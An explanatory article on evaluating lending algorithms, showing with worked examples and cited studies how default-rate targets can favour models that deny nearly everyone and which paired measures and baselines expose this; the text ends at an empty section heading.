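# Testing high-stakes lending algorithms continuously, and why a model that denies every loan can look low-risk

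## How a lending model decides and how its results are counted

A lending algorithm is a computer program that helps a lender decide whether to grant a loan. Most such programs estimate the probability that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay as agreed within a stated period, such as the first year of the loan. The lender compares that estimate with a cut-off and approves or denies the application. Lenders have used statistical formulas of this kind, called credit scores, since the mid-twentieth century. Many now also use machine learning, in which a program derives the formula from records of many past loans.

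Lenders often judge these programs by the default rate, the share of approved loans that default. Defaults cost money, and enough of them can cause a bank to fail. But a lender can usually reduce defaults by denying more people, and a lender that denies everyone will have none, however poorly its program tells good risks from bad. Anyone testing a lending algorithm therefore has to consider the applicants it turned away, but the lender's own records contain very little about them.

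In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to lend), but only 26% had fully deployed it. Not all of those firms are lenders. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarizes meetings between the European Central Bank and thirteen of the large banks it supervises, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. That ratio overstates how common the practice was among large supervised banks, because the ten made up about 67% of all those that reported such systems in production, which implies a total of roughly fifteen. All ten scored credit with older machine-learning techniques rather than generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

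Fewer lenders let a program decide alone. *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a mid-2026 survey of 300 banking executives. In it, 10% said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks, and 76% expected it to within five years. SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey, and executives' expectations are weak evidence of what their banks will do.

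### The parties and the stakes

The applicant supplies the data and is affected by the decision. The lender is the deploying organisation, which uses the model to make decisions about people, whether it built the model or bought it. The lender may also use a vendor, a company that supplies a model, a score or data.

Most of the banks in the ECB workshops built their own models, though often with outside data or software. The wider financial sector relies more on suppliers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an account of a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that UK firms class as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The survey also covers insurers, investment firms and every use of AI, so it doesn't show the share for credit models. In the survey, 34% of respondents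 named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. A lender that cannot see how a purchased score is calculated will find it hard to explain a rise in denials.

A validator checks the model independently of the people who built it. Banks usually assign this work to their risk and compliance staff, called the second line of defence. Internal auditors form the third line. According to an ECB newsletter, banks are still working to make sure that both lines oversee AI adequately. The supervisor is a public authority outside the bank that monitors its soundness or its treatment of customers.

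A lending decision is high-stakes partly because it can settle whether someone buys a home or keeps a business open, and partly because the lender and the applicant have unequal power. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) study automated systems that institutions use for decisions affecting well-being and opportunity. They point out that a small number of decision-makers can act on a system's output, while the many people it affects can only respond, appeal or contest. A lender spreads its mistakes over thousands of loans, while an applicant has one application. A single change to the lender's settings can alter the answer for everyone who applies that month.

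### From an application to a decision

An applicant may have a steady income and pay the rent on time but have never borrowed. Lenders call such a person "thin file" because their credit history is too sparse to support a confident score. The lender collects an application form, a report from a credit bureau (a company that records people's borrowing) and, with the applicant's permission, a year of bank transactions.

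A program then turns the raw records into variables. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) lists typical variables from twelve months of account activity: average income, how much that income fluctuates, regular commitments, the frequency of overdrafts, and the money left each month after essential spending. The choice of variables affects who gets a loan. A self-employed person with uneven earnings may look risky if the lender measures only the stability of monthly income, but much less risky if it also measures savings and whether the person has paid every bill.

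The lender or vendor has already fitted the model to past borrowers known to have repaid or defaulted, by searching for the combination of variables that best separated the two groups. The model then uses the new applicant's variables to estimate the probability of default, say 7%. If the model is sound, about seven in a hundred applicants with this profile would default, but the lender cannot tell from the estimate whether this particular applicant would be one of them.

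The lender now applies its threshold, the predicted risk above which it denies the application. With a threshold of 10%, an applicant with a predicted risk of 7% passes. The lender also applies policy rules, such as a minimum age, a cap on debt relative to income and perhaps a minimum length of credit history. A person reviews some applications, often because the prediction is close to the threshold, the loan is large or the documents conflict.

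Human involvement in lending decisions varies, even where banks describe a "human in the loop." At the banks the ECB met, models supported human decisions on most credit, but small retail loans often went through automatically. Some banks counted a person as in the loop even if that person only explained decisions to customers who asked. A tester who reads that an application "had human review" should find out whether the reviewer could have changed the decision.

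If the lender approves a loan, it pays out the money and finds out months or years later whether the borrower defaulted. If it denies the loan, it normally closes the file.

### The prediction and the decision rule

The model only produces the 7% prediction. The decision rule then combines it with a threshold and the lender's policies to reach a decision. Liu and colleagues argue for keeping predictions, final decisions and outcomes separate in this way. Their reason is that developers mostly test such systems for predictive accuracy, and accurate predictions can still fail to improve people's outcomes.

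Where does a threshold come from? In the simplest account, from money. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 100 and a default costs it 900. Lending to an applicant with default probability p then brings an expected profit of

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 900

which is positive only when p is below 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%. In general the break-even threshold is the gain from a repaid loan divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a default. Real lenders also weigh the cost of funds, the capital they must hold and how much of a bad debt they can recover, and a cautious board may simply pick a lower number. The calculation leaves out the applicant's side altogether.

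Either part can cause excessive denial. Suppose the model puts our applicant's risk at 14% when it should be 7%. The applicant fails a reasonable threshold because the prediction is wrong. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 7%, but the lender has cut its threshold to 5% or refuses anyone with less than two years of credit history. The applicant is still refused, and retraining the model would not help.

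To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a log that records, for each application, the predicted probability, the threshold in force that day, any policy rule that applied, whether a person reviewed the file, and the final decision. The tester can then apply last year's threshold to the same predictions and count how many denials disappear. The tester can't do this if the log keeps only "approved" or "denied".

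A high number of denials also needs a baseline for comparison. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's earlier idea of a "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what an organisation would do without a predictive model. Usually, it would sort people by hand-written categories. For a lender, the alternative is likely to be an older scorecard or a loan officer, either of which may deny more people than the new model does. Several of the banks in the ECB workshops ran AI models beside their older tools, at least at first, which lets a tester compare the two tools' results for the same applicants.

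### Four possible results

An application's result depends on whether the lender approved the loan and whether the applicant would repay it. The four possible results are labelled here with the letters that the formulas below use for their counts.

| | Applicant repays, or would have | Applicant defaults, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Lender approves | A: approved and repaid (observed) | B: approved and defaulted (observed) |
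| Lender denies | C: denied and would have repaid (not observed) | D: denied and would have defaulted (not observed) |

The lender sees only the top row. It knows how many people it denied, which is the sum of C and D, but it doesn't know C or D separately. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which the outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Lenders occasionally learn a little more, for instance when a credit bureau's records show that a denied applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This evidence is still indirect, because the other loan may have had a different size or interest rate, and both affect whether people repay. Lenders can estimate the missing row, but every method relies on assumptions or on deliberately approving some people the model would deny.

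Group C consists of missed good borrowers. Lenders often miss them without making a mistake. In the earlier example, the lender earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. If a hundred people apply, each with a correctly predicted default probability of 15%, on average 85 would repay, bringing in 8,500, and 15 would default, costing 13,500. Lending to the whole group would lose 5,000, so the lender denies all of them and misses about 85 good borrowers. It could not have identified them from the information it had. Better information might have, and this is the usual argument for adding bank-transaction data. A count of missed good borrowers therefore measures the harm of denial to applicants and to the lender's own business, but a tester needs further evidence before calling any one of those denials unreasonable.

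### The basic measures

N is the number of applicants with a final decision, so N = A + B + C + D. Four of the common measures are then simple fractions.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Can the lender compute it from its own records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | share of approved loans that default | B / (A + B) | Yes, once the loans have run long enough |
| Approval rate | share of all applicants who are approved | (A + B) / N | Yes |
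| Base rate | share of all applicants who would default if everyone were approved | (B + D) / N | No, D is unknown |
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that match the outcome | (A + D) / N | No, D is unknown |

The default rate is the share of approved borrowers who default. It is easy to confuse with the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who would default if approved. A lender with any skill at choosing borrowers will have a default rate below the base rate. Accuracy counts approving a borrower who defaults and denying one who would have repaid as one mistake each, even when one costs the lender nine times as much as the other.

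Two further measures concern the predictions themselves, before any threshold. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", after the graph from which statisticians first read it.) To compute it, pair every defaulter with every repayer:

AUC = (pairs in which the defaulter has the higher predicted risk + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

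An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what chance would give. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had predicted risks of 30% and 8%, and three who repaid had 12%, 6% and 3%. Matching each borrower who defaulted with each who repaid gives six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly and gets only the 8% and 12% pair wrong, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies, for every value p,

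share of defaulters among people with predicted risk p = p

A validator groups borrowers with similar predictions and compares the average prediction with the share who defaulted. Among 1,000 borrowers with predictions near 4%, about 40 should default. If only 20 do, the model overstates risk in that range by a factor of two.

A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Doubling all five predictions in the AUC example gives 60%, 16%, 24%, 12% and 6%. The order is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.83. But with a threshold of 10%, the lender would now deny four of the five people instead of two, a change that a validator who reported only the AUC would miss.

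Validators can compute AUC and calibration only for people whose repayment they know, usually past borrowers chosen by an earlier model or loan officer. The "accuracy" they report usually covers the same group rather than all N applicants. A model that is well calibrated for these borrowers may be poorly calibrated for the people who were denied, who may differ in ways the data never captured. If a bank buys its model, the vendor's figures may also describe another bank's borrowers. An AUC of 0.80 may be correct for those borrowers but not for the buyer's. Liu and colleagues warn that performance varies widely even between similar settings, so users often cannot rely on the results a vendor supplies.

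## Why a model that denies every loan can look safe

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 1,000 of them would default if they got it, a base rate of 10%. A real lender could not know this, but in an invented example we can specify every applicant's outcome. The table compares four ways of handling these applicants. The names "model A" and "model B" are unrelated to the letters in the earlier formulas.

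| Policy | Approved | Approved and default | Missed good borrowers | Default rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| Model A | 7,000 | 350 | 2,350 | 5% | 73% |
| Model B | 500 | 5 | 8,505 | 1% | 14.9% |
| Deny all | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | undefined (0/0) | 10% |

Model B achieves a 1% default rate by refusing 95% of applicants, most of whom would have repaid. A bank that looked only at default rates would still prefer it to model A.

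A model that denies every loan produces no defaults, but its default rate is undefined because the rate divides defaults by approved loans, and both are zero. The reported figure then depends on how the software handles this case. If a programmer substitutes 0 to avoid an error message, the lender's dashboard will show a default rate of 0%, the best possible result.

Other software gives the opposite impression. Precision is the share of cases labelled positive that really are positive, so if "positive" means "will repay", precision is one minus the default rate. According to its documentation, *sklearn.metrics.precision_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, returns 0 by default and gives a warning when no cases are labelled positive. A model that denied everyone would then appear to have a default rate of 100%. The function can also leave undefined values out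 of averages. If a lender averaged default rates across its customer segments this way, the average would omit any segment in which it had stopped lending. A tester should find out how the lender's software treats an empty group and ask for the number of approvals beside every default rate.

### Accuracy and the commoner answer

The model that denies everyone has the lowest accuracy of the four in the example. Nine in ten of these applicants would repay, so approving everyone is more accurate than denying everyone. The accuracy of denying everyone always equals the base rate, which is the share of applicants who would default, and the accuracy of approving everyone is one minus that rate. Denying everyone is therefore more accurate only if more than half of the applicants would default. If 6,000 of the 10,000 would default, denying everyone would be 60% accurate and approving everyone 40%.

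Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, tested several models on 2,000 credit card clients, 22.1% of whom had defaulted. Predicting the more common outcome (the majority class), "no default", for every client was 77.9% accurate but caught no defaulters. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 82.1% accurate. The gap of about four points makes the forest look barely worth using, but its AUC was 0.79, far above the 0.5 that results from giving every client the same answer.

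Trained models can also give every applicant the majority answer. In *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026) trained four standard machine-learning models on about 246,000 loan applications from a data set with a default rate of roughly 8%. Three of the four cleared every applicant they were tested on, with an accuracy of about 92%. Those three had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72, so they ranked applicants by risk better than chance. They still cleared everyone because the software labelled someone a defaulter only when the predicted probability of default passed 50%, which hardly ever happens when so few people default. Tanna and colleagues deliberately left that cut-off unchanged to keep their comparison even, so the result describes untuned models rather than a working lender's system. On a second set of loans, the most accurate of the four models, at 87.5%,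 caught none of the defaulters and had the lowest AUC.

A lender that selects models by accuracy therefore risks approving nearly everyone, while one that selects by default rate risks denying nearly everyone. A model that does either is degenerate, meaning it gives all or nearly all cases the same answer. When selecting by accuracy, a tester can guard against this by comparing the model's score with that of a constant answer on the same data, or by using balanced accuracy, which the next section explains.

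### Tightening the threshold step by step

Model A and model B could be the same model with different thresholds. Suppose a well-calibrated model sorts the 10,000 applicants into six groups: 500 people with a 1% risk of default, 2,500 at 3%, 3,000 at 6%, 1,000 at 9%, 2,000 at 15% and 1,000 at 35%. The lender starts by approving everyone, then lowers its threshold in steps. The last column shows how many more good borrowers the lender turns away at each step for every additional default it prevents.

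| Threshold | Approved | Defaults | Default rate | Missed good borrowers | Extra good borrowers denied per default prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0 | – |
| 20% | 9,000 | 650 | 7.2% | 650 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 7,000 | 350 | 5.0% | 2,350 | 5.7 |
| 7% | 6,000 | 260 | 4.3% | 3,260 | 10.1 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 80 | 2.7% | 6,080 | 15.7 |
| 2% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 8,505 | 32.3 |
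| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 9,000 | 99.0 |

The default rate falls at every step until the model approves no loans and the rate can't be calculated. The model is the same in every row, and its AUC stays at about 0.75 because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

The rate falls because each cut removes the riskiest people still being approved, which requires a model that ranks applicants by risk better than chance. If the lender denied half of its applicants by coin toss, it would expect 500 defaults among 5,000 loans, and the rate would still be 10%. The number of defaults would halve, however, so a manager could meet a target for total losses by denying people at random, but not a target for a lower default rate.

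In the previous section's example, a default cost the lender 900 and a repaid loan earned 100, so it took nine repaid loans to cover one default. The lender should therefore stop lowering the threshold at 10%. Each further cut rejects more than nine good borrowers for every default it prevents, yet the headline figure keeps improving. A credit committee that lowers the threshold after every bad quarter could move far down this table without anyone deciding to stop lending, because each cut would seem to have worked.

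*Comment: Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress—Credit Scoring* (2006) explains that lenders need to control the rate at which they decline applications. A model that outputs only "default" or "repay" fixes that rate, so credit scoring normally uses a predicted probability and an adjustable cut-off. A lender can move the cut-off to respond to a recession, but it can also move it to lower its default rate without improving its model.

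The same problem appears in real data when investors judge loans by default alone. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) examined finished loans from LendingClub, an American online platform that graded its loans from A to G. Borrowers had failed to repay 19.56% of the finished loans. Grade A had the lowest default rate, so an investor who wanted only to avoid default should have bought just grade A loans. The paper then combined default risk with a measure of profit.

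Targets for losses are often one-sided as well. *A Learning and Control Perspective for Microfinance* (Kurniawan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) cites a World Bank suggestion that microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people on low incomes, keep overdue loans to no more than 5%. Overdue loans and defaults are not quite the same, but a 5% ceiling on defaults would work similarly. The lender in the example could meet it with 7,000 loans or with 500.

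### Equal approval rates, calibration and consistency

Adding more measures helps only if a model that gives every applicant the same answer does badly on at least one of them. If a lender denies everyone, a discrimination test that compares approval rates between men and women will find no gap, because both rates are 0%. Kurniawan and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to this kind of gap from the score that their lending algorithm is designed to maximize, so the penalty is zero when nobody gets a loan. They also describe a penalty for falling short of a target approval rate, which would be largest for a lender that denied everyone.

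Calibration has a similar weakness. A program that assigned a 10% risk of default to each of the 10,000 applicants would be perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them would default. It would also be useless for choosing between them, because the lender would approve everybody with a threshold of 10% and deny everybody with a threshold of 9%.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, accidentally produced such a model while comparing ways to build simple scores with small whole-number weights. They used one data set, 41,188 records of a bank's marketing calls, to predict whether the customer opened an account, which 11.3% did. For one method, rounding turned every weight into zero and left only a constant, so the model predicted an 11.9% chance for everyone. Its calibration error on the training data was 0.6%, the lowest of all the methods they compared, but its AUC was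 0.500, no better than chance. Ustun and Rudin chose their final models by AUC for this reason. The same arithmetic applies to any outcome, including loan default.

Auditors want to rerun an old application and get the same answer. A traditional scorecard provides this automatically, but systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may answer differently each time. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, measured how consistent such systems are when several AI agents share a decision. Each agent is a language model with an assigned role, such as extracting figures or listing risks. The first agents read the case and pass written reports along a chain, and the last one picks an action from a short list.

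Han wrote 32 financial cases, eight each on credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing, and ran each case five times with chains of one to fifty agents. All of them used the same small language model. Agreement is the share of the five runs that gave a case its most frequent answer, averaged over the cases. Differentiation measures how far those most frequent answers vary from case to case:

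differentiation = entropy of the answers across cases / log(number of permitted answers)

Entropy measures spread, so differentiation is 0 if every case gets the same answer and 1 if the cases divide evenly among the permitted answers. Han computed differentiation for each of the four types of case and averaged the results.

Agreement was 0.912 with one agent, fell to 0.750 with five and recovered to 0.875 with forty. An auditor who tracked only agreement would have seen the recovery as an improvement and missed that differentiation had dropped from 0.324 with one agent to 0.086 with forty. A single agent cleared some of the eight money-laundering alerts and escalated others, whereas the forty-agent chain escalated them all.

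Han then repeated the experiment on 32 real applications for home-equity credit lines. A simple statistical model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 for review and approved 10, so a system that could tell the applications apart had plenty of differences to find. These are some of the results for the small language model:

| Agents | Agreement | Differentiation | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
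| 1, with randomness switched off | 1.000 | 0.000 | approve 32 |
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.000 | approve 32 |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.739 | refer 22, deny 7, approve 3 |
| 10 | 0.619 | 0.615 | deny 19, refer 13 |
| 30 | 0.763 | 0.439 | deny 26, refer 6 |
| 50 | 0.744 | 0.213 | deny 30, refer 2 |

In the top row, the system reproduced its own records exactly in all 32 cases. It also approved every applicant, including the 12 whom the statistical model had denied. With fifty agents, the system denied nearly everyone. Its decisions split 30 to 2, which gives an entropy of 0.234, or 0.213 after dividing by log 3. Agreement was still higher than with ten agents. A larger language model with fifty agents referred 30 applications and denied two, so the answer a chain reaches seems to vary with the model.

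These experiments don't show how often lenders' systems behave this way. They used few cases and mostly small models. Adding agents also changed how much text each system had to process, so the length of the chain may not be the cause. The differentiation score is unstable with so few cases. When Han recalculated one forty-agent result from three runs instead of five, it moved from 0.214 to 0.414. A stronger commercial model, tested only on the invented cases, began with a much higher score of 0.749 but lost 68% of it in the longest chain Han tried.

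Han proves one conclusion mathematically, so it doesn't depend on the sample. Repeating single cases and measuring how well the answers agree can't reveal that a model gives every case the same answer, because a model that is always right and a model that always denies are both perfectly repeatable. A tester needs to compare the model's answers across at least two cases with different correct answers. For a lender, that could mean rerunning some applications that plainly deserve approval and some that plainly don't.

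### Goodhart's law and the profit objection

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the measure itself. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about British monetary policy in the 1970s. When nobody's pay depends on the default rate, a low rate is fair evidence that a lender chooses its borrowers well. Once a bonus depends on it, staff can reduce the rate either by building a better model, which may take a year and fail, or by lowering the risk threshold for denying a loan, which takes an afternoon.

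A lender earns interest only on the loans it makes, so denying everyone would put it out of business. A tester is therefore unlikely to meet a model that rejects every applicant for long. But the people who set the approval threshold may still make it too strict if they don't bear the cost of lost business. Suppose a bank pays its risk team according to losses and its sales team according to lending volume. The risk team loses nothing when a good borrower goes elsewhere, so it has an incentive to keep tightening the threshold unless someone senior weighs losses against lending volume.

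A lender can also deny everyone in one segment and stay profitable overall. Suppose model A's 7,000 approvals include 400 people with thin credit files, 40 of whom default. If the lender stops approving thin-file applicants, it has 6,600 loans and 310 defaults, and its default rate falls from 5.0% to 4.7%. Its overall approval rate falls from 70% to 66%, which looks like ordinary caution, but 360 people who would have repaid no longer get loans. The lender also stops collecting repayment records for thin-file applicants, so later retraining may never correct the model.

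Sometimes profit itself recommends shutting out a segment. In the microfinance model of Kurniawan and colleagues, a denial scores zero, a repaid loan earns the interest and a default loses the principal. The lender should then approve an applicant only if

probability of repayment ≥ (1 − e) / (1 + r)

where r is the interest rate and e is a bonus for making any loan at all. They set r at 0.35. With no bonus, the applicant needs a repayment probability of at least 74%. If the lender knows too little about a village to tell its residents apart and puts everyone's chance of repayment at 70%, it will maximize its expected profit by denying the whole village. A bonus of 0.1 lowers the requirement to about 67% and reverses the decision. Kurniawan and colleagues include the bonus to encourage more approvals, and note that governments and development agencies often subsidize such lenders. Without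 some reward of this kind, a lender can follow its profit calculation correctly and still shut out every good borrower in a group.

Organizations that don't lend for profit have gone further and cut off loans completely. In the United States, colleges can opt out of the federal student loan program. The government can penalize colleges whose former students default too often. For Pew Charitable Trusts' *Denied* (2008), researchers asked community colleges outside the program why they had opted out. The most common reason was fear that student defaults would bring sanctions and threaten the college's access to other federal aid. These opt-outs left 20% of Black community college students without access to federal loans, compared with 9% of white students.

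The colleges made these decisions without an algorithm, in response to a default rate that no other measure offset. One California district withdrew from the federal loan program after an analysis projected that its rate would rise above 31%, Higher Ed Dive reported. Under a rule due to take effect in 2014, a college would face sanctions if its rate stayed above 30% for three years in a row. TICAS, the Institute for College Access and Success, counted more than 260,000 California students at community colleges that didn't offer federal loans in 2015–16. In North Carolina, 53% of community college students had no access to them.

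The colleges had a serious argument. According to a WFDD radio report, they reasoned that under sanctions students could also lose their Pell grants, which are federal grants for people with low incomes, and that most community college students did not need loans. In the California district, far more students used other forms of aid. Pew Charitable Trusts, however, judged the risk of sanctions to be much more manageable than colleges commonly assumed. The precaution also hurt students who did need to borrow, and no college's default rate would include that harm.

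The pressure has since returned. The US Department of Education resumed collecting defaulted student loans in May 2025, after a pause. In *Impacts of Federal Loan Default Collections and Cohort Default Rates*, Shears and Beer told California's community colleges that monitoring of their default rates had also resumed. KCUR (2025) reported that colleges trying to prevent defaults would have to wait three years for the official figures, which would be too late to avoid sanctions. A college that left the loan program would not have to wait for those figures.

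TICAS had proposed a partial remedy years earlier. It wanted the department to publish each college's borrowing rate, the share of students who take out loans, next to its default rate, according to NASFAA's *Report Many Community College Students Blocked From Federal Loans* (2016). Readers could then see whether a college's default rate was low because students repaid their loans or because hardly any of them could borrow.

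## Choosing measures that a deny-everyone model fails

A college that has to publish its borrowing rate beside its default rate can't look good by making no loans. A lender can build the same protection into its tests. It has to decide what the model is for, assign a cost to both bad approvals and wrong denials, pair every measure of losses with a measure of access to credit, and compare each candidate model with trivial alternatives. Before anyone sees the results, it should also set the limits a model must meet.

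### The purpose and the price of a mistake

"Reduce defaults" is a poor goal because denying everyone achieves it. "Approve as many applicants as possible while keeping the default rate below 6%" is better, and so is "earn as much as we can without approving fewer first-time borrowers than last year". These two goals can favour different models, so the lender should choose between them at the start.

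Next, the lender prices its mistakes. Take $800 as the profit on a repaid loan and $5,000 as the loss on a default, in place of the earlier 100 and 900. The expected profit on an applicant with default probability p is now

(1 − p) × 800 − p × 5,000 = 800 − 5,800p

which reaches zero at the new break-even point, where p is 800/5,800, or 13.8%.

Small errors in these amounts can change the lending decision for many people. In the invented pool of 10,000 applicants, lending to all 2,000 who had a 15% risk of default would lose $140,000. But if the lender could recover another $1,000 from each defaulter, the break-even point would rise to 800/4,800, or 16.7%, and the same 2,000 loans would earn $160,000. The loss figure therefore needs checking against the lender's actual recoveries.

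The loss also depends on when the borrower stops paying. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, describe how one large American online lender allows for this. It estimates a cumulative loss rate, the share of the loan it expects never to collect:

cumulative loss rate = sum over all periods of f(t) × (P(t) − R(t)) / P(0)

Here f(t) is the probability of default in period t, P(t) is the amount still owed, R(t) is the amount the lender expects to recover, and P(0) is the original loan amount. A borrower who defaults in month 30 of a three-year loan has already repaid most of it and costs the lender far less than one who defaults in month two.

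With both mistakes priced, the four policies from the earlier example look very different. The table also gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good borrowers a model approves and the share of defaulters it denies. In the letters of the earlier formulas,

balanced accuracy = ½ × [A / (A + C) + D / (B + D)]

Model A approves 6,650 of the 9,000 good borrowers (73.9%) and denies 650 of the 1,000 defaulters (65%), which averages to 69.4%.

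| Policy | Approval rate | Default rate | Profit | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 100% | 10% | $2.2m | 50% |
| Model A | 70% | 5% | $3.57m | 69.4% |
| Model B | 5% | 1% | $0.371m | 52.5% |
| Deny all | 0% | undefined | $0 | 50% |

Model B has the lowest default rate of the three policies that make any loans, but it earns about a tenth as much as model A. The lender would do better approving everyone than using model B.

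### Paired measures, trivial baselines and limits

Every measure that improves when the lender makes fewer loans needs to be paired with one that gets worse. The default rate should be reported with the approval rate, and total losses with the number of loans or an estimate of how many good borrowers were denied.

When both the approval rate and the default rate change, it can be hard to tell which model is better. For example, the old model might approve 70% of applicants with a 5% default rate, and a new one 65% with 4.6%. The lender can compare them by holding one rate fixed. It can have each model approve the 7,000 applicants it ranks as safest and compare the default rates, or adjust each model's threshold until the default rate is 5% and compare the approval rates. A model that denies everyone cannot be used in the first comparison, which requires 7,000 approvals. In the second, a model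 that gives every applicant the same score can only approve everyone or no one. Approving everyone would lead to a 10% default rate, above the 5% target, so its approval rate is zero.

The lender should then run an approve-all model, a deny-all model and its current model on the same applications as the candidate. The approve-all model shows what the lender would earn without screening applicants, and the deny-all model shows which measures can look good when no loans are made. The current model is the realistic alternative because it will stay in use if the candidate fails.

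Trivial baselines can also reveal faults unrelated to strictness. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a 12-month default rate of 15.2%. The simplest was a logistic regression, a statistical formula for estimating probabilities. Its AUC was 0.734, so it ranked applicants fairly well. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result (1 for default, 0 for repayment), was 0.162. Lower is better, and a program that predicted 15.2% for every applicant would score 0.152 × 0.848, or about 0.129. Unless defaults were much more common in the test applications than in the whole set, the model's probabilities were worse than a constant guess. A lender that compared them with a 13.8% threshold could deny far too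 many or far too few people.

The last step before seeing the results is to set limits. Our lender might require a default rate of at most 6%, an approval rate of at least 60%, and at least as much profit as its current model makes. Approve-all breaks the first limit, while model B and deny-all break the second. The written rule should say that an undefined default rate counts as a failure. A lottery that approved 60% of applicants would meet the approval requirement but, like the earlier coin toss, would not lower the default rate.

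The ceiling on defaults should not simply be set at the break-even point. Approving everyone gives a default rate of 10%, below the break-even point of 13.8%, but loans to the 1,000 riskiest applicants would lose the lender a total of $1.23 million. The break-even point applies to each applicant, but the default rate is an average, so it can stay low when safe borrowers offset very risky ones.

Overall figures can also hide the exclusion of one group. If the lender stopped approving thin-file applicants, as in the earlier example, it would still meet the 60% approval floor, and its profit would fall by only $88,000, to $3.482 million. To catch this, the lender needs an approval floor for each segment it cares about.

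Some lenders already set such limits. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's review of an online lending platform, explains that some institutions decide in advance how far a fairer replacement model's performance may drop, for instance by 5%, before they reject it. Some take the figure from their ordinary monitoring, so if a 5% drop would not make them rebuild a model, they don't reject a replacement for it either. However, several experts told American Banker, for *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, that lenders would game any accuracy and fairness figures that regulators prescribed. Setting limits in pairs makes gaming harder, because tightening the threshold to meet one limit moves the model towards breaking the other.

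### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it detects | A bad model that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate at a fixed approval rate | Poor choice of borrowers for a given number of loans | One that overstates everyone's risk, and will deny too many once the lender applies its real threshold |
| Approval rate at a fixed default rate | Denials that a better ranking would avoid | One that approves many people but shuts out a small group |
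| Balanced accuracy | Constant answers, which always score 50% | One that is much too strict where defaults are rare |
| AUC | Poor ranking | One that ranks well but has a threshold that denies everyone |
| Calibration | Overstated or understated risk | One that gives every applicant the base rate |
| Profit | A threshold too strict or too loose for the lender's own interests | One that denies a group whose business is worth little |

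AUC causes the most trouble in practice because readers can easily mistake it for an assessment of the whole system. As the earlier threshold table showed, AUC stays the same whether the model approves everyone or no one. If a validation report gives an AUC without a threshold and an approval rate, readers can't tell whether the lender is denying too many people.

Balanced accuracy has a subtler weakness: it weights errors by the base rate alone, whatever the lender actually gains or loses. In the pool of 10,000, denying one more defaulter raises it by 1/2,000 and denying one more good borrower lowers it by 1/18,000, so one defaulter counts as much as nine good borrowers. Balanced accuracy is always highest when the lender denies everyone whose risk exceeds the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, this threshold is close to our lender's break-even point of 13.8%. If only 2% of applicants would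 default, one defaulter would count as much as 49 good borrowers, and balanced accuracy would be highest if the lender denied everyone with a risk above 2%, most of whom would be profitable customers.

Profit correctly measures the lender's gains and losses but leaves out the applicant's. Rejecting a good borrower costs the lender $800 and may keep the applicant from getting a home. A lender with a social purpose could add an amount h to the value of each repaid loan for the borrower's benefit, much like the bonus in Kurniawan and colleagues' microfinance model. The break-even point becomes (800 + h) / (5,800 + h). An h of $200 raises it to 16.7%, enough to admit the 2,000 people with a 15% risk. Default also hurts borrowers by damaging their credit records and leaving them in debt, and including that harm in the calculation would lower the break-even point again.

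Han's differentiation measure detects a model that gives everyone the same answer, and it needs no repayment data, though a model that sorted people arbitrarily could score well on it. Balanced accuracy requires the most data, because it depends on whether denied applicants would have repaid, which the lender hasn't observed. Repayment data is also missing whenever a candidate model would approve people the lender has turned away.

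A tester can first check the ranking with either AUC or the default rate at a fixed approval rate, then check the size of the probabilities with calibration, and finally check the threshold with profit and the approval rate. If the ranking and calibration are sound but approvals are low, the tester should look at the threshold and policy rules before asking anyone to retrain the model.

### Comparing groups of applicants

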